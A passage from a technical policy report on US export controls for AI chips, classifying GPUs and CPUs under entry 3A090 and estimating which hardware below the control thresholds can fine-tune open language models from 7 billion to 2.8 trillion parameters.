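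Older copies are more likely to mislead about destinations. The January 2025 text requires a licence to ship 3A090.a chips anywhere in the world. That requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced and has now formally rescinded. The new rule also uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence".

### Classifying the cards

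The table applies the test to the hardware in the earlier examples and to some alternatives. The TPP values come from the makers' published peak speeds, except the Apple value, which is a rough estimate. Density is listed only where it affects the result.

| Chip or machine | Memory | TPP | Density | For datacenters? | Under 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T4 | 16 GB | 1,040 | – | Yes | No |
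| V100 | 32 GB | 2,000 | 2.5 | Yes | No |
| L4 | 24 GB | 1,936 | 6.6 | Yes | Yes, 3A090.a |
| A40 | 48 GB | 2,395 | 3.8 | Yes | Yes, 3A090.b |
| H20 | 96 GB | 2,368 | 2.9 | Yes | No, but a letter restricts it |
| A100 | 80 GB | 4,992 | – | Yes | Yes, 3A090.a |
| H200 | 141 GB | 15,800 | – | Yes | Yes, 3A090.a |
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | 2,272 | – | No | No |
| RTX 4090D | 24 GB | 4,707 | – | No | No |
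| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 5,285 | – | No | Yes, 3A090.a |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | 3,602 | – | No | No |
| RTX 5090D | 32 GB | 4,750 | – | No | No |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 6,704 | – | No | Yes, 3A090.a |
| RTX A6000 | 48 GB | 2,477 | – | No | No |
| RTX 6000 Ada | 48 GB | 5,828 | – | No | Yes, 3A090.a |
| RTX PRO 5000 | 72 GB | 4,284 | – | No | No |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | 8,000 | – | No | Yes, 3A090.a |
| DGX Spark | 128 GB, shared | 2,000 | – | No | No |
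| Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 128 GB, shared | about 1,500 | – | No | No |
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | up to 512 GB, shared | under 2,000 | – | No | No |

For the RTX 3090, the legal test uses the nominal speed of 142 TFLOPS, which gives a TPP of 142 × 16 = 2,272, rather than the 71 TFLOPS that training software can use. Using the lower speed is an easy mistake. It wouldn't change the result for this card, but it would for the RTX 4090, whose TPP would come out at about half its real value and well under the limit.

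Using a speed that assumes sparsity causes the opposite error. Nvidia advertises the 72 GB version of the RTX PRO 5000, a workstation card, with 2,142 TOPS. That figure is for 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity. The dense speed is half that, 1,071 TOPS, so the TPP is 4,284. Someone who forgot to halve the advertised figure would get a TPP of 8,568 and wrongly classify the card as controlled.

The RTX 4090D and RTX 5090D are slower versions of the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 that Nvidia made for China. Both have a total processing performance just under the 4,800 threshold. The RTX 4090D has 89% of the RTX 4090's peak speed and the same amount of memory.

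#### When marketing decides

The RTX A6000 has a TPP of 2,477 and a density of 3.9, which would put it under 3A090.b if Nvidia sold it for servers, but Nvidia sells it for workstations. The A40 is covered by 3A090.b because Nvidia sells it for servers, although it has the same chip design and 48 GB of memory as the A6000 and is slightly slower. The two cards are nearly interchangeable for fine-tuning.

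The L4 is slower than the RTX 3090 and has the same amount of memory, yet it falls under the stricter 3A090.a because it is a datacenter card with a small chip. The V100, a much older datacenter card, is slightly faster than the L4, but its chip is so large that its performance density stays below every limit.

The rule doesn't define "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*, an alert from the law firm Akin Gump, notes that a later set of corrections didn't explain the phrase either. The phrase refers to how the maker designs and markets the chip, so putting RTX 3090s in a server room doesn't make them datacenter chips.

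The best evidence of how a chip was designed and marketed is what its maker publishes. Exporters who notify the government about a chip under one of the procedures described below must include a datasheet or similar document showing this. Other clues are whether the card has its own fans or relies on a server's airflow, and what the software licence allows. Nvidia's licence for its gaming drivers, for example, prohibits most datacenter use. A workstation card whose brochure also recommends it for servers would be a doubtful case, and the maker's own classification would then be better evidence than an analyst's guess.

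### Demonstrations that ran on controlled chips

Although the RTX 4090 is a gaming card, it is export-controlled because it exceeds the 4,800 limit by 10%. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned all of Qwen2.5-72B on four RTX 4090s, and KVCache-AI trained adapters on DeepSeek-V3 with two. These runs show that fine-tuning doesn't require datacenter accelerators, but because they used controlled chips, they don't show that it is possible on uncontrolled ones.

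Applying the result to a below-threshold card requires a separate argument, which is fairly strong for the 72-billion-parameter run. The RTX 4090D has the same 24 GB of memory, runs the same software and should take a little under 6 hours for the 10 million tokens instead of 5. The argument would be weaker for a result that depended on a feature older cards lack, such as 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point arithmetic.

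The two 48 GB RTX 4090s in KVCache-AI's test need more care to classify, because RTX 4090s with that much memory are conversions by independent workshops. Doubling a card's memory doesn't change its TPP, so a converted RTX 4090 is still controlled and a converted RTX 4090D is still outside the entry.

By contrast, Yuan and colleagues' results on the RTX 3090 and RTX A6000, and the work on romanized Nepali with two T4s, are direct evidence about below-threshold cards. The A100, A800, H100, H200 and GH200 results all come from controlled chips.

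### Machines with shared memory

Some desktop computers let the CPU and GPU share one large pool of memory. Nvidia's DGX Spark has 128 GB, and Apple sold its Mac Studio with up to 512 GB. All such machines in the table are outside 3A090, although the 512 GB Mac Studio has more than three times as much memory as an H200.

Nvidia advertises the DGX Spark as having a petaflop of AI performance, but this figure is again for 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity. The dense speed is 500 TFLOPS, which gives a TPP of 2,000. On the marketing question, Nvidia presents the Spark as a desktop computer, although "DGX" is also the name of its datacenter systems.

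These machines are slow for the amount of memory they have. The DGX Spark reads its memory at 273 GB/s, compared with 936 GB/s for the RTX 3090. Slow memory matters less for training than for generating text. Software is a further obstacle on the Mac and the AMD machine, because the streaming programs described earlier were written for Nvidia cards.

A machine's shape doesn't determine whether it is export-controlled either. Nvidia also builds a desk-side machine, the DGX Station, around one of its fastest datacenter chips. That chip's TPP is many times the limit, so the DGX Station would be controlled even if Nvidia sold it only for home use.

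### Server processors

The entry covers chips with "one or more digital processing units", so the Intel server chips that run KTransformers fastest need checking too. They are closer to the limits than one might expect.

Each core with Intel's matrix units can do 2,048 8-bit operations per clock cycle. The Xeon Platinum 8488C in KVCache-AI's test has 48 cores, so at its base clock of 2.4 GHz it reaches 236 TOPS, or a TPP of about 1,890. Its four dies cover about 1,600 square millimetres, which gives a density of 1.2 and puts the chip outside entry 3A090. At its highest clock of 3.8 GHz, however, the TPP is about 2,990 and the density is 1.9, which would put it under 3A090.b.

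Newer chips have higher TPP. The Xeon 6980P has 128 cores, and its TPP is about 4,200 at the base clock of 2.0 GHz and 6,700 at 3.2 GHz. By this calculation, at the base clock it would fall under 3A090.b unless its dies covered more than 2,600 square millimetres, and at 3.2 GHz it would exceed the 4,800 limit regardless of die area. Note 2 would not exempt these chips, because they are server chips.

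This arithmetic doesn't settle whether these CPUs are controlled. The rule uses the highest speed the maker claims in a manual or brochure, and the cores may not all be able to run at top clock speed while using their matrix units. The entry lists GPUs, neural processors and co-processors as examples, but not CPUs, though the list isn't exhaustive. An analyst should check the exact model in Intel's published export classifications before describing a KTransformers machine as uncontrolled.

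The software achieves far less than the theoretical peak. KVCache-AI measured about 18 TFLOPS for the expert layers at 16 bits, which would correspond to a TPP of only 288.

Processors without matrix units fall well below the limits. AMD's 128-core EPYC 9755, for example, comes to about 1,100 by the same method. The limits on CPUs hardly matter for dense models like the running example, because streaming programs use the CPU only for the optimizer's updates, which an older server processor can handle.

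### Where memory does enter the rules

Neither 3A090.a nor 3A090.b mentions memory. The quantized fine-tuning job in the running example needs about 52 GB, which could fit on a single RTX PRO 5000, a card below the control threshold. The RTX 4090 is controlled but can hold less than half of the job.

#### High-bandwidth memory as a component

A third part of the entry, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit next to the processor in most datacenter accelerators. It applies to memory that moves more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre of its package. A stack of HBM3 moves about 819 GB/s and has a package area of roughly 110 square millimetres, which works out to over 7 GB/s per square millimetre.

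The control applies to HBM on its own, not to a finished accelerator that contains it, so it mainly affects companies that want to build accelerators. It doesn't cover gaming cards, whose GDDR7 memory provides about 112 GB/s from a package of about 170 square millimetres, or 0.7 GB/s per square millimetre. Ordinary RAM is slower still, so the control doesn't cover the 872 GB of host memory needed for full fine-tuning of the running example. It also doesn't cover the SSDs that can replace part of that memory.

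#### The January 2026 licensing rule

Memory bandwidth also affects how the government treats licence applications. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider an application for China or Macau case by case if the chip has a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s. Applications for chips at or above either limit face a presumption of denial.

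The two limits are just above the specifications of particular chips. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X is even closer to the limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s. Applicants must also report how much memory the chip's package contains, but the rule does not limit that amount.

This rule affects who may get a licence but doesn't change which chips need one, so an H200 sold under licence is still a controlled chip. The rule does make it less safe to conclude that a Chinese company can't do a job because the job needs a controlled chip, since the company may be able to buy the chip lawfully.

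#### Limits set by letter

The government can also impose a licence requirement by writing to a company. In April 2025, Nvidia told investors it had received such a notice for the H20 and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to stay under the published limits. Its TPP of 2,368 and density of 2.9 are just below the limits of 2,400 and 3.2, but it has 96 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s.

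None of the below-threshold gaming and workstation cards comes near 4,000 GB/s, but they may be subject to a lower limit that neither side has published. In August 2025, Nvidia released a second version of the RTX 5090D, with memory reduced from 32 GB to 24 GB and bandwidth from 1,792 GB/s to 1,344 GB/s. The published rules did not require these reductions, and press reports at the time mentioned a limit of about 1,400 GB/s. The RTX 3090, RTX 4090D, RTX A6000 and RTX PRO 5000 are all under that figure.

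Such letters bind the company that receives them but don't appear in the control list. An analyst who classifies a chip only from the published text can therefore miss a restriction, particularly for Nvidia and AMD products going to China.

### What a licence requirement means for a gaming card

Controlled chips are legal to own and use. People in the United States and most allied countries can buy an RTX 5090 and fine-tune a model on it without government permission. Export controls restrict shipping the card to certain destinations or to companies headquartered there.

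According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restores the licence requirement for three groups of countries, one of which consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. Computers that contain a controlled chip fall under related entries, so putting an RTX 5090 into a PC doesn't avoid the requirement.

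#### License Exception NAC

Exporters of gaming cards can use a simpler procedure than applying for a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* lets them ship some controlled chips to China and other embargoed destinations after notifying the government. It excludes chips, such as the A100, that both meet the limits in 3A090.a and are designed or marketed for datacenters. The RTX 5090 is eligible because it is a gaming card, and the A40 is eligible because it falls only under 3A090.b.

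The exporter first needs a written purchase order. It then submits a notice at least 25 days before shipping, giving the chip's TPP and density, and evidence of how the maker markets it. By the end of the 25 days, the exporter learns whether it may use the exception or must apply for a licence. One notice can cover repeat shipments to the same end user, up to the quantity and value listed in the notice.

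NAC doesn't override other restrictions. An exporter can't use it to supply a company on the Entity List, such as Zhipu AI, or to avoid the sanctions on countries such as Iran and Russia. Those restrictions can also apply to below-threshold cards, so falling outside 3A090 doesn't mean a card can be exported to anyone.

The conditions suit a company that orders a batch of cards for its own use, but not shops. The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance on the notices allows only one end user per notice and doesn't allow a distributor to be a party. A wholesaler can't name the thousands of people who will eventually buy its stock, which helps explain why Nvidia designed slower cards for China instead of relying on the exception.

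A companion exception, ACA, covers some less sensitive destinations without advance notice. It also covers transfers within China. The owner of an RTX 4090 that reached China lawfully can therefore generally sell it to another person there, again with a written purchase order and subject to the restrictions on particular buyers. As a result, export controls do little to restrict the cards that China imported before November 2023.

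If NAC isn't available, an exporter can apply for a licence. The RTX 5090, with a TPP of 6,704 and memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s, is within the January 2026 limits for case-by-case review. But the policy covers only shipments from the United States to end users in China or Macau, so a card sent directly from a factory elsewhere in Asia still faces a presumption of denial.

The exporter must also arrange for an independent American laboratory to test samples, show that the sale won't delay orders from American customers, and keep total shipments to China and Macau at or below half of those to customers in the United States. A large manufacturer might meet these conditions for a datacenter product, but a dealer with a few hundred gaming cards probably won't try.

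#### Checks in American shops

The retailer Micro Center has started requiring RTX 5090 buyers to show photo identification, state where they will install the card and promise that it will stay in the country, as Morales reported in October in *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge* (2026). Micro Center's form also asks for the intended use and the name of the end user if that isn't the buyer, according to 快科技's *离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书* (2026). The store refuses to sell to anyone who intends to export the card, or to resell or transfer it in a way that takes it out of the United States.

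TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) notes that the form follows federal guidance on preventing diversion, but no federal rule appears to require it. The evidence for the policy is thin. TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* traces it to one Reddit user who bought a complete PC with the card inside. 快科技 adds that someone else described a similar but longer form at another retailer the previous summer, and that Micro Center had not commented.

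The form would do little to stop a determined smuggler, because it doesn't record the card's serial number, so investigators couldn't use the form alone to link a card found abroad to its buyer. It may still deter people who would have bought a card or two to resell abroad, and it gives the shop a record of large or repeated purchases. It doesn't hinder someone in the United States who wants to fine-tune a model at home, and none of the reports mentions similar checks on cards below the threshold.

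### Chinese accelerators

Chinese companies can also buy accelerators from Chinese suppliers, with no American exporter involved. Huawei's Ascend 910B has 64 GB of memory, and the 910C, which combines two processor dies, has 128 GB. The 910C's reported speed of about 780 TFLOPS at 16 bits gives a TPP of around 12,500, well above the A100's. Smaller companies also make cards, such as Moore Threads' MTT S4000, which has 48 GB.

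Either Huawei chip has enough memory for quantized fine-tuning of the running example without offloading. Huawei maintains an extension that lets PyTorch, the standard software library for training, run on its chips. LLaMA-Factory, the training tool that KTransformers plugs into, also supports them. Many of the memory-saving tools described earlier, like other programs that rely on code written specifically for Nvidia GPUs, need adapting first. An Ascend owner may therefore be able to run ordinary LoRA easily but have trouble getting memory use down to the published minimum.

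The controls on American sales don't cover these chips, but the United States also claims authority over foreign chips made with American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule keeps the worldwide scope of this claim for advanced computing chips. In May 2025, the Bureau warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910-series chips anywhere could violate the export rules. That warning matters to a multinational company with business in the United States, but it is unlikely to stop a laboratory in China that has no such business.

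American rules have more effect on how many of these chips are made. Contract manufacturers must presume that an advanced logic chip is a 3A090.a datacenter chip unless they can show otherwise in one of a few approved ways, such as packaging it outside China and certifying that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November 2026 rule narrows these options for designers from countries that face a licence requirement. Export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limit the supply of the other main component.

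This kind of shortage is a serious problem for a company that wants tens of thousands of accelerators to train a new model. Fine-tuning a downloaded model may take only one or a few, so a Chinese organisation that already has some Ascend chips could use them for the job in the running example without importing anything.

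## Verdicts for models from 7 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters

With enough host memory, cards below the export-control threshold can probably train adapters on every reference model up to a trillion parameters. Direct evidence from such cards only goes up to about 24 billion parameters for full fine-tuning and 70 billion for quantized fine-tuning. For larger models, the verdicts are based on tests with export-controlled gaming cards or on arithmetic alone.

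In the table, "demonstrated" means someone ran the job, or one very close to it, and described the hardware. "Calculated" means the job should fit in memory and finish in a reasonable time, but the evidence includes no such run. Everything in the third column is demonstrated unless marked unknown. LoRA here means training adapters on a frozen 16-bit model.

| Model | Method | Smallest documented hardware | Controlled chip? | Below-threshold replacement |
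|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Full | One RTX 3090 | No | Demonstrated |
| 7 billion | LoRA | Two RTX 4090s (8 billion) | Yes | Calculated: one RTX 3090 |
| 7 billion | Quantized | Two T4s | No | Demonstrated |
| 14 billion | Full | One RTX 3090 | No | Demonstrated |
| 14 billion | LoRA | One RTX 4090 (MoE) | Yes | Calculated: one RTX 3090 |
| 14 billion | Quantized | One 24 GB gaming card (33 billion) | Depends on card | Calculated: one RTX 3090 |
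| 32 billion | Full | One RTX 4090 | Yes | Calculated: one RTX 3090 |
| 32 billion | LoRA | Unknown | – | Calculated: two RTX A6000s |
| 32 billion | Quantized | One 24 GB gaming card | Depends on card | Calculated: one RTX 3090 |
| 72 billion | Full | One RTX 4090 with SSDs | Yes | Calculated: one RTX 3090 |
| 72 billion | LoRA | One B200 (80-billion MoE) | Yes | Calculated: one RTX 3090, streaming |
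| 72 billion | Quantized | Two 24 GB gaming cards | No, with RTX 3090s | Demonstrated |
| 120 billion | Full | One H200 | Yes | Calculated: one RTX A6000 |
| 120 billion | LoRA | Unknown | – | Calculated: one RTX A6000, streaming |
| 120 billion | Quantized | Unknown | – | Calculated: two RTX A6000s |
| 671 billion | Full | Datacenter cluster | Yes | Calculated, from SSDs; needs new software |
| 671 billion | LoRA | Two 48 GB RTX 4090s | Yes | Calculated: two RTX A6000s |
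| 671 billion | Quantized | Eight B200s (744 billion) | Yes | Calculated; needs new software |
| 1 trillion | Full | Unknown (hosted service) | Unknown | Calculated, from SSDs; needs new software |
| 1 trillion | LoRA | Two RTX 4090s | Yes | Calculated: cards of equal memory |
| 1 trillion | Quantized | Unknown | – | Calculated; needs new software |
| 2.8 trillion | Full | Unknown | Unknown | Calculated, from SSDs; needs new software |
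| 2.8 trillion | LoRA | 64 GB300s | Yes | Unknown |
| 2.8 trillion | Quantized | Unknown | – | Calculated; needs new software |

### Carrying a result over to a slower card

Many of these entries depend on whether an RTX 3090 can reproduce results obtained on an RTX 4090. For streaming programs, the memory result also holds on the 3090, so only the running time changes.

A slower GPU increases the time less than proportionally. In Yang and Wen's test with 16 sequences, the RTX 4090 computed for 170 milliseconds per layer and then waited 27 milliseconds for the CPU. A card half as fast would compute for 340 milliseconds and would not have to wait, so the layer would take only 1.7 times as long. Slow cards therefore suit offloading well, because the rest of the computer has more time to finish its work while they compute.

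Yang and Wen also ran SlideFormer on a below-threshold card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT, which is a gaming card with 20 GB of memory and a TPP of about 1,650. They report over 95% of the card's peak fine-tuning speed, and the same figure for models of up to 24 billion parameters on both AMD and Nvidia cards in a PC with 256 GB of RAM. This is the largest full fine-tuning result on a below-threshold card in the table's evidence. The test measured speed on synthetic text, so it shows that the job runs but not what the model learns.

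Older cards can still fail because they lack a required feature. The RTX 3090 supports BF16, which all these programs use, but has no hardware for 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point arithmetic. The T4 and V100 also lack BF16, and KVCache-AI lists both as unsupported by its GPU code, which needs a card from Nvidia's 2020 generation or later. The verdicts for large models therefore apply to cards like the RTX 3090, RTX A6000 and RTX 4090D, not to every uncontrolled GPU.

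### 7 to 14 billion parameters

One 24 GB card is enough for any method. Yuan and colleagues fully fine-tuned models of both sizes on an RTX 3090, in a workstation that someone could buy second-hand.

Less powerful hardware is often enough. The 128 GB PC that Yang and Wen describe for Llama-3.1-8B needs only an RTX 4080, a 16 GB gaming card that is also below the threshold. For LoRA on a 14-billion-parameter MoE model, KVCache-AI measured about 6 GB of GPU memory and 30 GB of host memory, compared with 32 GB of GPU memory using standard software. Its documentation gives two speeds for this model, 530 and 228 tokens per second, so 10 million tokens would take about 5 or 12 hours.

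There is less evidence for the smallest models in this range. *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs* (2025) used an RTX 4060 with 8 GB of memory, but trained only a 1.5-billion-parameter model on it. Quantized fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model needs 6 GB, not counting activations, so it might fit on the same card if the training texts are short.

### 32 to 72 billion parameters, and the running example

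Quantized fine-tuning has been well demonstrated since 2023, when Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on one 48 GB card. In March 2024, the research company Answer.AI released free software for quantized fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model on two 24 GB gaming cards, such as the RTX 3090. Neither job needed a datacenter chip, and the methods have improved since.

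Researchers have fully fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter models with more than one program, though all the runs used export-controlled chips. On Yang and colleagues' workstation with four RTX 4090s, both SlideDP and SlideFormer completed the fine-tuning, SlideDP at 240 TFLOPS and SlideFormer at about 154. Yuan and colleagues, an independent group, fully fine-tuned a model of that size on one H200.

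A further check is whether the layers fit on a 24 GB card. Adding layers to a model costs a streaming program no GPU memory, but making the layers wider does. Yuan and colleagues measured this by widening a test model while keeping the number of layers fixed:

| Width | Feed-forward width | GPU memory allocated |
|---|---|---|
| 3,584 | 18,944 | 3.8 GB |
| 7,168 | 37,888 | 11.1 GB |
| 8,960 | 47,360 | 16.0 GB |
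| 10,752 | 56,832 | 21.8 GB |
| 12,544 | 66,304 | 28.4 GB |

The running example's layers are 8,192 wide, but their feed-forward matrices are narrower than those in the second row, so each layer has slightly fewer parameters than a layer of that test model. The running example should need about 11 GB. That leaves 13 GB on an RTX 3090, enough for the 6.5 GB of activations that one sequence of 4,096 tokens needs with checkpointing. A dense model with layers as wide as those in the fourth row would barely load.

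The running example can therefore use any of these setups, all of them below the threshold:

| Method | GPU | Host memory | Time for 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized | One RTX PRO 5000, 72 GB | Any ordinary amount | About 8 hours |
| Quantized, short texts | One RTX A6000 | Any ordinary amount | About 16 hours |
| Quantized | Three RTX 3090s, used in turn | Any ordinary amount | About 30 hours |
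| Full | One RTX A6000 | 872 GB | 21–42 hours |
| Full | One RTX 3090 | 872 GB | 40–80 hours |
| Full, moments on SSD | One RTX 3090 | About 300 GB | 42–86 hours |

The quantized times are estimated as three quarters of the full fine-tuning time at the same GPU speed. Expanding the 4-bit weights will add some time. The RTX PRO 5000 row is also based on the card sustaining 40% of its peak speed. The longer times for full fine-tuning allow for the drop in speed that Yang and colleagues saw at this size, and the SSD row is based on 100 large steps.

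The running example does not need an export-controlled chip. This has nearly been demonstrated for the quantized version. For the full version, it rests on a calculation with few weak points, since the full version has already run on another 24 GB card and the same kind of program has run on the RTX 3090 with a smaller model. Most people would be better off with the quantized version, because ten million tokens are well within what adapters can hold. The exception is a long branching procedure, for which LoRA is unproven.

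A deadline could change this answer. Fifty quantized runs on one RTX A6000 would take about 33 days, and fifty full runs on one RTX 3090 would take at least 83 days. A user with a deadline could buy more cards of the same kind before looking for a faster one.

### 120 billion parameters

Yuan and colleagues fully fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B on one H200 with 1.5 TB of host memory. An H200 has nearly three times the memory of an RTX A6000 and is several times faster, so the result may well not apply to the A6000.

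Each of the model's 36 layers takes about 6.7 GB at 16 bits. Two buffers for weights and two for gradients therefore take 27 GB of GPU memory, before activations. This is too much for a 24 GB card unless the program streams the experts in smaller groups, but it leaves about 20 GB free on a 48 GB card. The H200 has 93 GB more than a 48 GB card, which was convenient but not essential.

The speed difference matters less than it seems, because the H200 in this test used a PCIe Gen4 link, the same type as the RTX A6000. Each step loads the weights three times, or 720 GB. At the 26 GB/s that Yuan and colleagues measured on such a link, the transfer takes 28 seconds on either card. With 100,000 tokens in the batch, the arithmetic would take about 53 seconds on an RTX A6000, if the card handled the experts as efficiently as it handles a dense model. On an H200, the arithmetic would probably take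 less time than the transfer, so the card would spend much of the step waiting for weights.

By this estimate, the RTX A6000 would take about twice as long as the H200. One hundred steps would take an hour and a half, or a working day if the small experts cut the speed to a fifth of the estimate. The result should therefore hold for a 48 GB card, but not for a 24 GB card with the present software. The expensive part is the 1.44 TB of host memory, which is needed with any GPU and rules out a desktop PC.

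Quantized fine-tuning needs far less memory. The 65 GB model and its attention adapters should fit on one RTX PRO 5000 if the training texts are short. Adapters on all the experts add 20 GB, so two RTX A6000s are the safer choice.

### 671 billion to 1 trillion parameters

KVCache-AI trained adapters on DeepSeek-V3 with two RTX 4090s converted to 48 GB each. Two RTX A6000s have the same amount of memory per card, so they could use the same layout. Four RTX 3090s also have 96 GB in total, but the user would have to divide the layers among four cards.

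The method doesn't seem to require the RTX 4090. The program needs the model in BF16, which avoids the 8-bit arithmetic that the RTX 3090 lacks. It splits the model by layer, so fast links between the cards matter little. KVCache-AI lists the RTX 3090 as supported for running models. Its default build settings for the fine-tuning software are for other cards, but it tells users to change them to suit their GPU.

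The loss of speed should also be small, because the CPU does most of the computation. Of DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters, about 20 billion are in experts on the CPU and 17 billion are on the GPUs. For the 8,192 tokens in a step, the GPUs' share is about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations. An RTX 4090 sustaining 100 TFLOPS would take 8 seconds and an RTX 3090 would take 27. The measured step took 203 seconds, so using RTX 3090s would lengthen it by about 9%, and 10 million tokens would take 3.1 days instead of 2.9. Even if the difference between the cards were three times as large, the job would finish in under four days.

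Kimi K2.5 should be even less sensitive to the choice of GPU. NVIDIA puts its active parameters at 32.86 billion. About 21 billion of those are in experts of the same size as DeepSeek-V3's, which would leave about 12 billion for the GPUs. If two RTX 4090s are enough, two RTX 3090s, which have the same memory, probably are too.

The processor is the less certain part, because KVCache-AI's tests used an Intel server chip whose export status needs checking. KVCache-AI's software can also train on processors without Intel's matrix units, and version 0.6.1 improved support for them, but KVCache-AI gives no training speed for DeepSeek-V3 on such a processor. If the experts took three times as long to run as on the Intel chip, each step would take about 100 seconds longer, and the job would take between four and five days.

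#### Full fine-tuning from SSDs

Full fine-tuning of a 671-billion-parameter model with Adam requires storing 8 to 11 TB of data, so someone without a cluster would have to keep most of it on SSDs.

Suppose the 16-bit weights stay in host memory, where they take 1.3 TB. The SSDs hold the master copy and the two moments, at 12 bytes per parameter:

671 billion × 12 bytes = 8.05 TB

Each step must read all of this and write it back, which moves 16.1 TB. At a combined 10 GB/s, that takes about 27 minutes, so a run of 1,000 steps would take nearly 19 days.

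The other parts of the step would mostly run during those 27 minutes. Loading the weights onto the GPU three times takes about 4 minutes in total over a 16 GB/s link. The arithmetic for 10 million tokens takes about 21 hours in total on a 30 TFLOPS card, a small part of the 19 days. More SSDs would therefore speed up the run, while a faster GPU would barely help.

Larger batches help most. Training on the same 10 million tokens in 100 steps of 100,000 tokens each would need 45 hours of SSD traffic. But the model may learn less from fewer updates, and the user could not know in advance whether 100 would be enough.

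The drives would also wear out. Each step writes 8 TB, so 1,000 steps write 8 PB. A typical 4 TB consumer drive is rated for around 2.4 PB of writes, so one run would use up more than 80% of the rated life of four drives. Twenty runs would take a year and use up the rated life of about 70 drives.

This remains a calculation. MegaTrain doesn't support SSDs, and SlideFormer streams whole layers, but DeepSeek-V3's layers are too large for a 24 GB card. Someone would have to write either a program that streams the experts in groups or a CPU version of FlashAdamW. The latter would need 3.4 TB of memory, which could fit in the RAM of a very large server.

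For a trillion parameters, the same method moves 24 TB per step, and 1,000 steps take 28 days. Fireworks AI offers full-parameter reinforcement learning on Kimi K2.5 as a private preview, which shows that such training is possible. The company manages the hardware and doesn't state what it uses, so the preview gives little indication of the minimum hardware needed.

### 2.8 trillion parameters

LMSYS has shown that adapters on Kimi K3 can be trained with reinforcement learning on 64 GB300s. Fireworks AI advertises adapter training on the model at a per-token price in *Kimi K3 on Fireworks*, presumably also using datacenter GPUs. Neither source shows the smallest machine that would work, because neither organization had reason to look for it.

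In theory, a single 48 GB card could fine-tune the 2.8-trillion-parameter model. At 4 bits, the model takes 1.5 TB, or about 16 GB for each of its 92 expert layers, so the card could hold two of these layers while the program streams the rest from host memory. Transferring the model three times per step over a 26 GB/s link would take about 3 minutes, or 5 hours for 100 steps of 100,000 tokens each. The computation for those 10 million tokens would take an RTX A6000 roughly a day at the speed it reaches with dense models. With adapters on all the experts, the job would need around 1.7 to 1.9 TB of host memory, which some servers already have.

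No known program fine-tunes K3 while keeping its weights in 4 bits and streaming them, and writing one would take considerable work. K3 has a new kind of attention, and its experts process a compressed version of each token using a different mathematical function from earlier models. LMSYS found that no existing code for running experts worked with K3 unchanged, and LMSYS's own trainer holds the model in 16 bits. Until someone publishes a trainer that streams 4-bit weights, the claim that K3 can be fine-tuned on a workstation remains an untested prediction.

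Full fine-tuning looks impractical for a small group. The SSD method would move 67 TB per step, which would take nearly two hours at 10 GB/s. One hundred steps would take 8 days and 1,000 would take 78 days, plus the time to load 5.6 TB of weights if they don't fit in RAM.

### Where datacenter chips become unavoidable

If "needed" means that the job can't run at all without the chip, no row of the table clearly requires a datacenter chip, because each has at least a conceivable route through host memory or SSDs. Some of those routes need software that nobody has written, which is a separate obstacle from lacking the chip.

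If "needed" means finishing in an acceptable time, export-controlled chips start to be needed for full fine-tuning at about 671 billion parameters. Without them, one run takes 19 days, which may be tolerable, but ten attempts would take about half a year. Training adapters for the same model takes about three days on gaming cards, so the choice of method matters more here than the size of the model.

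Reinforcement learning with long answers requires export-controlled chips at smaller model sizes, because offloading slows text generation far more than it slows training. This effect is large for Kimi K3.

Suppose a model writes 64 answers per round, each 131,072 tokens long, which is 32 times the length that LMSYS allowed. The cache for all this text takes about 255 GB, which is manageable. LMSYS gives 27 KB per token for K3, a twelfth of what the running example needs, plus a fixed state that comes to about 430 MB per answer.

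The main obstacle is time. With the attention weights on GPUs and the experts read from host memory at 200 GB/s, a single answer would take roughly 0.3 seconds per token, or 10 hours in total. Generating 64 answers together is more efficient, but their tokens would use about two thirds of the experts in every layer. To add one token to each answer, the processor would have to read nearly a terabyte, which takes 5 seconds. One round would take about a week, and sixty rounds would take 15 months. On GB300s, a single answer of this length would take 19 minutes at the speed LMSYS reports without further optimizations.

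Even so, the faster hardware doesn't strictly have to be export-controlled. About two dozen RTX PRO 5000s would have enough memory for the 4-bit model and the cache, and each reads its own memory several times faster than a server reads its RAM. It is unknown whether they could work together at a useful speed over ordinary links.

If "needed" means matching a well-equipped rival, datacenter chips are necessary from nearly the smallest model size upward. At any model size in the table, such a rival can run hundreds of experiments in the time a gaming card takes to run one.

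### What published adaptations used

Most published adaptations use much smaller models than the hardware would allow. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026) describes training models to operate software through its graphical interface. The researchers trained LoRA adapters for 2- and 4-billion-parameter models on one RTX 4090, and for 8-billion-parameter models on two. Their server, which they also used for testing, had eight of these cards.

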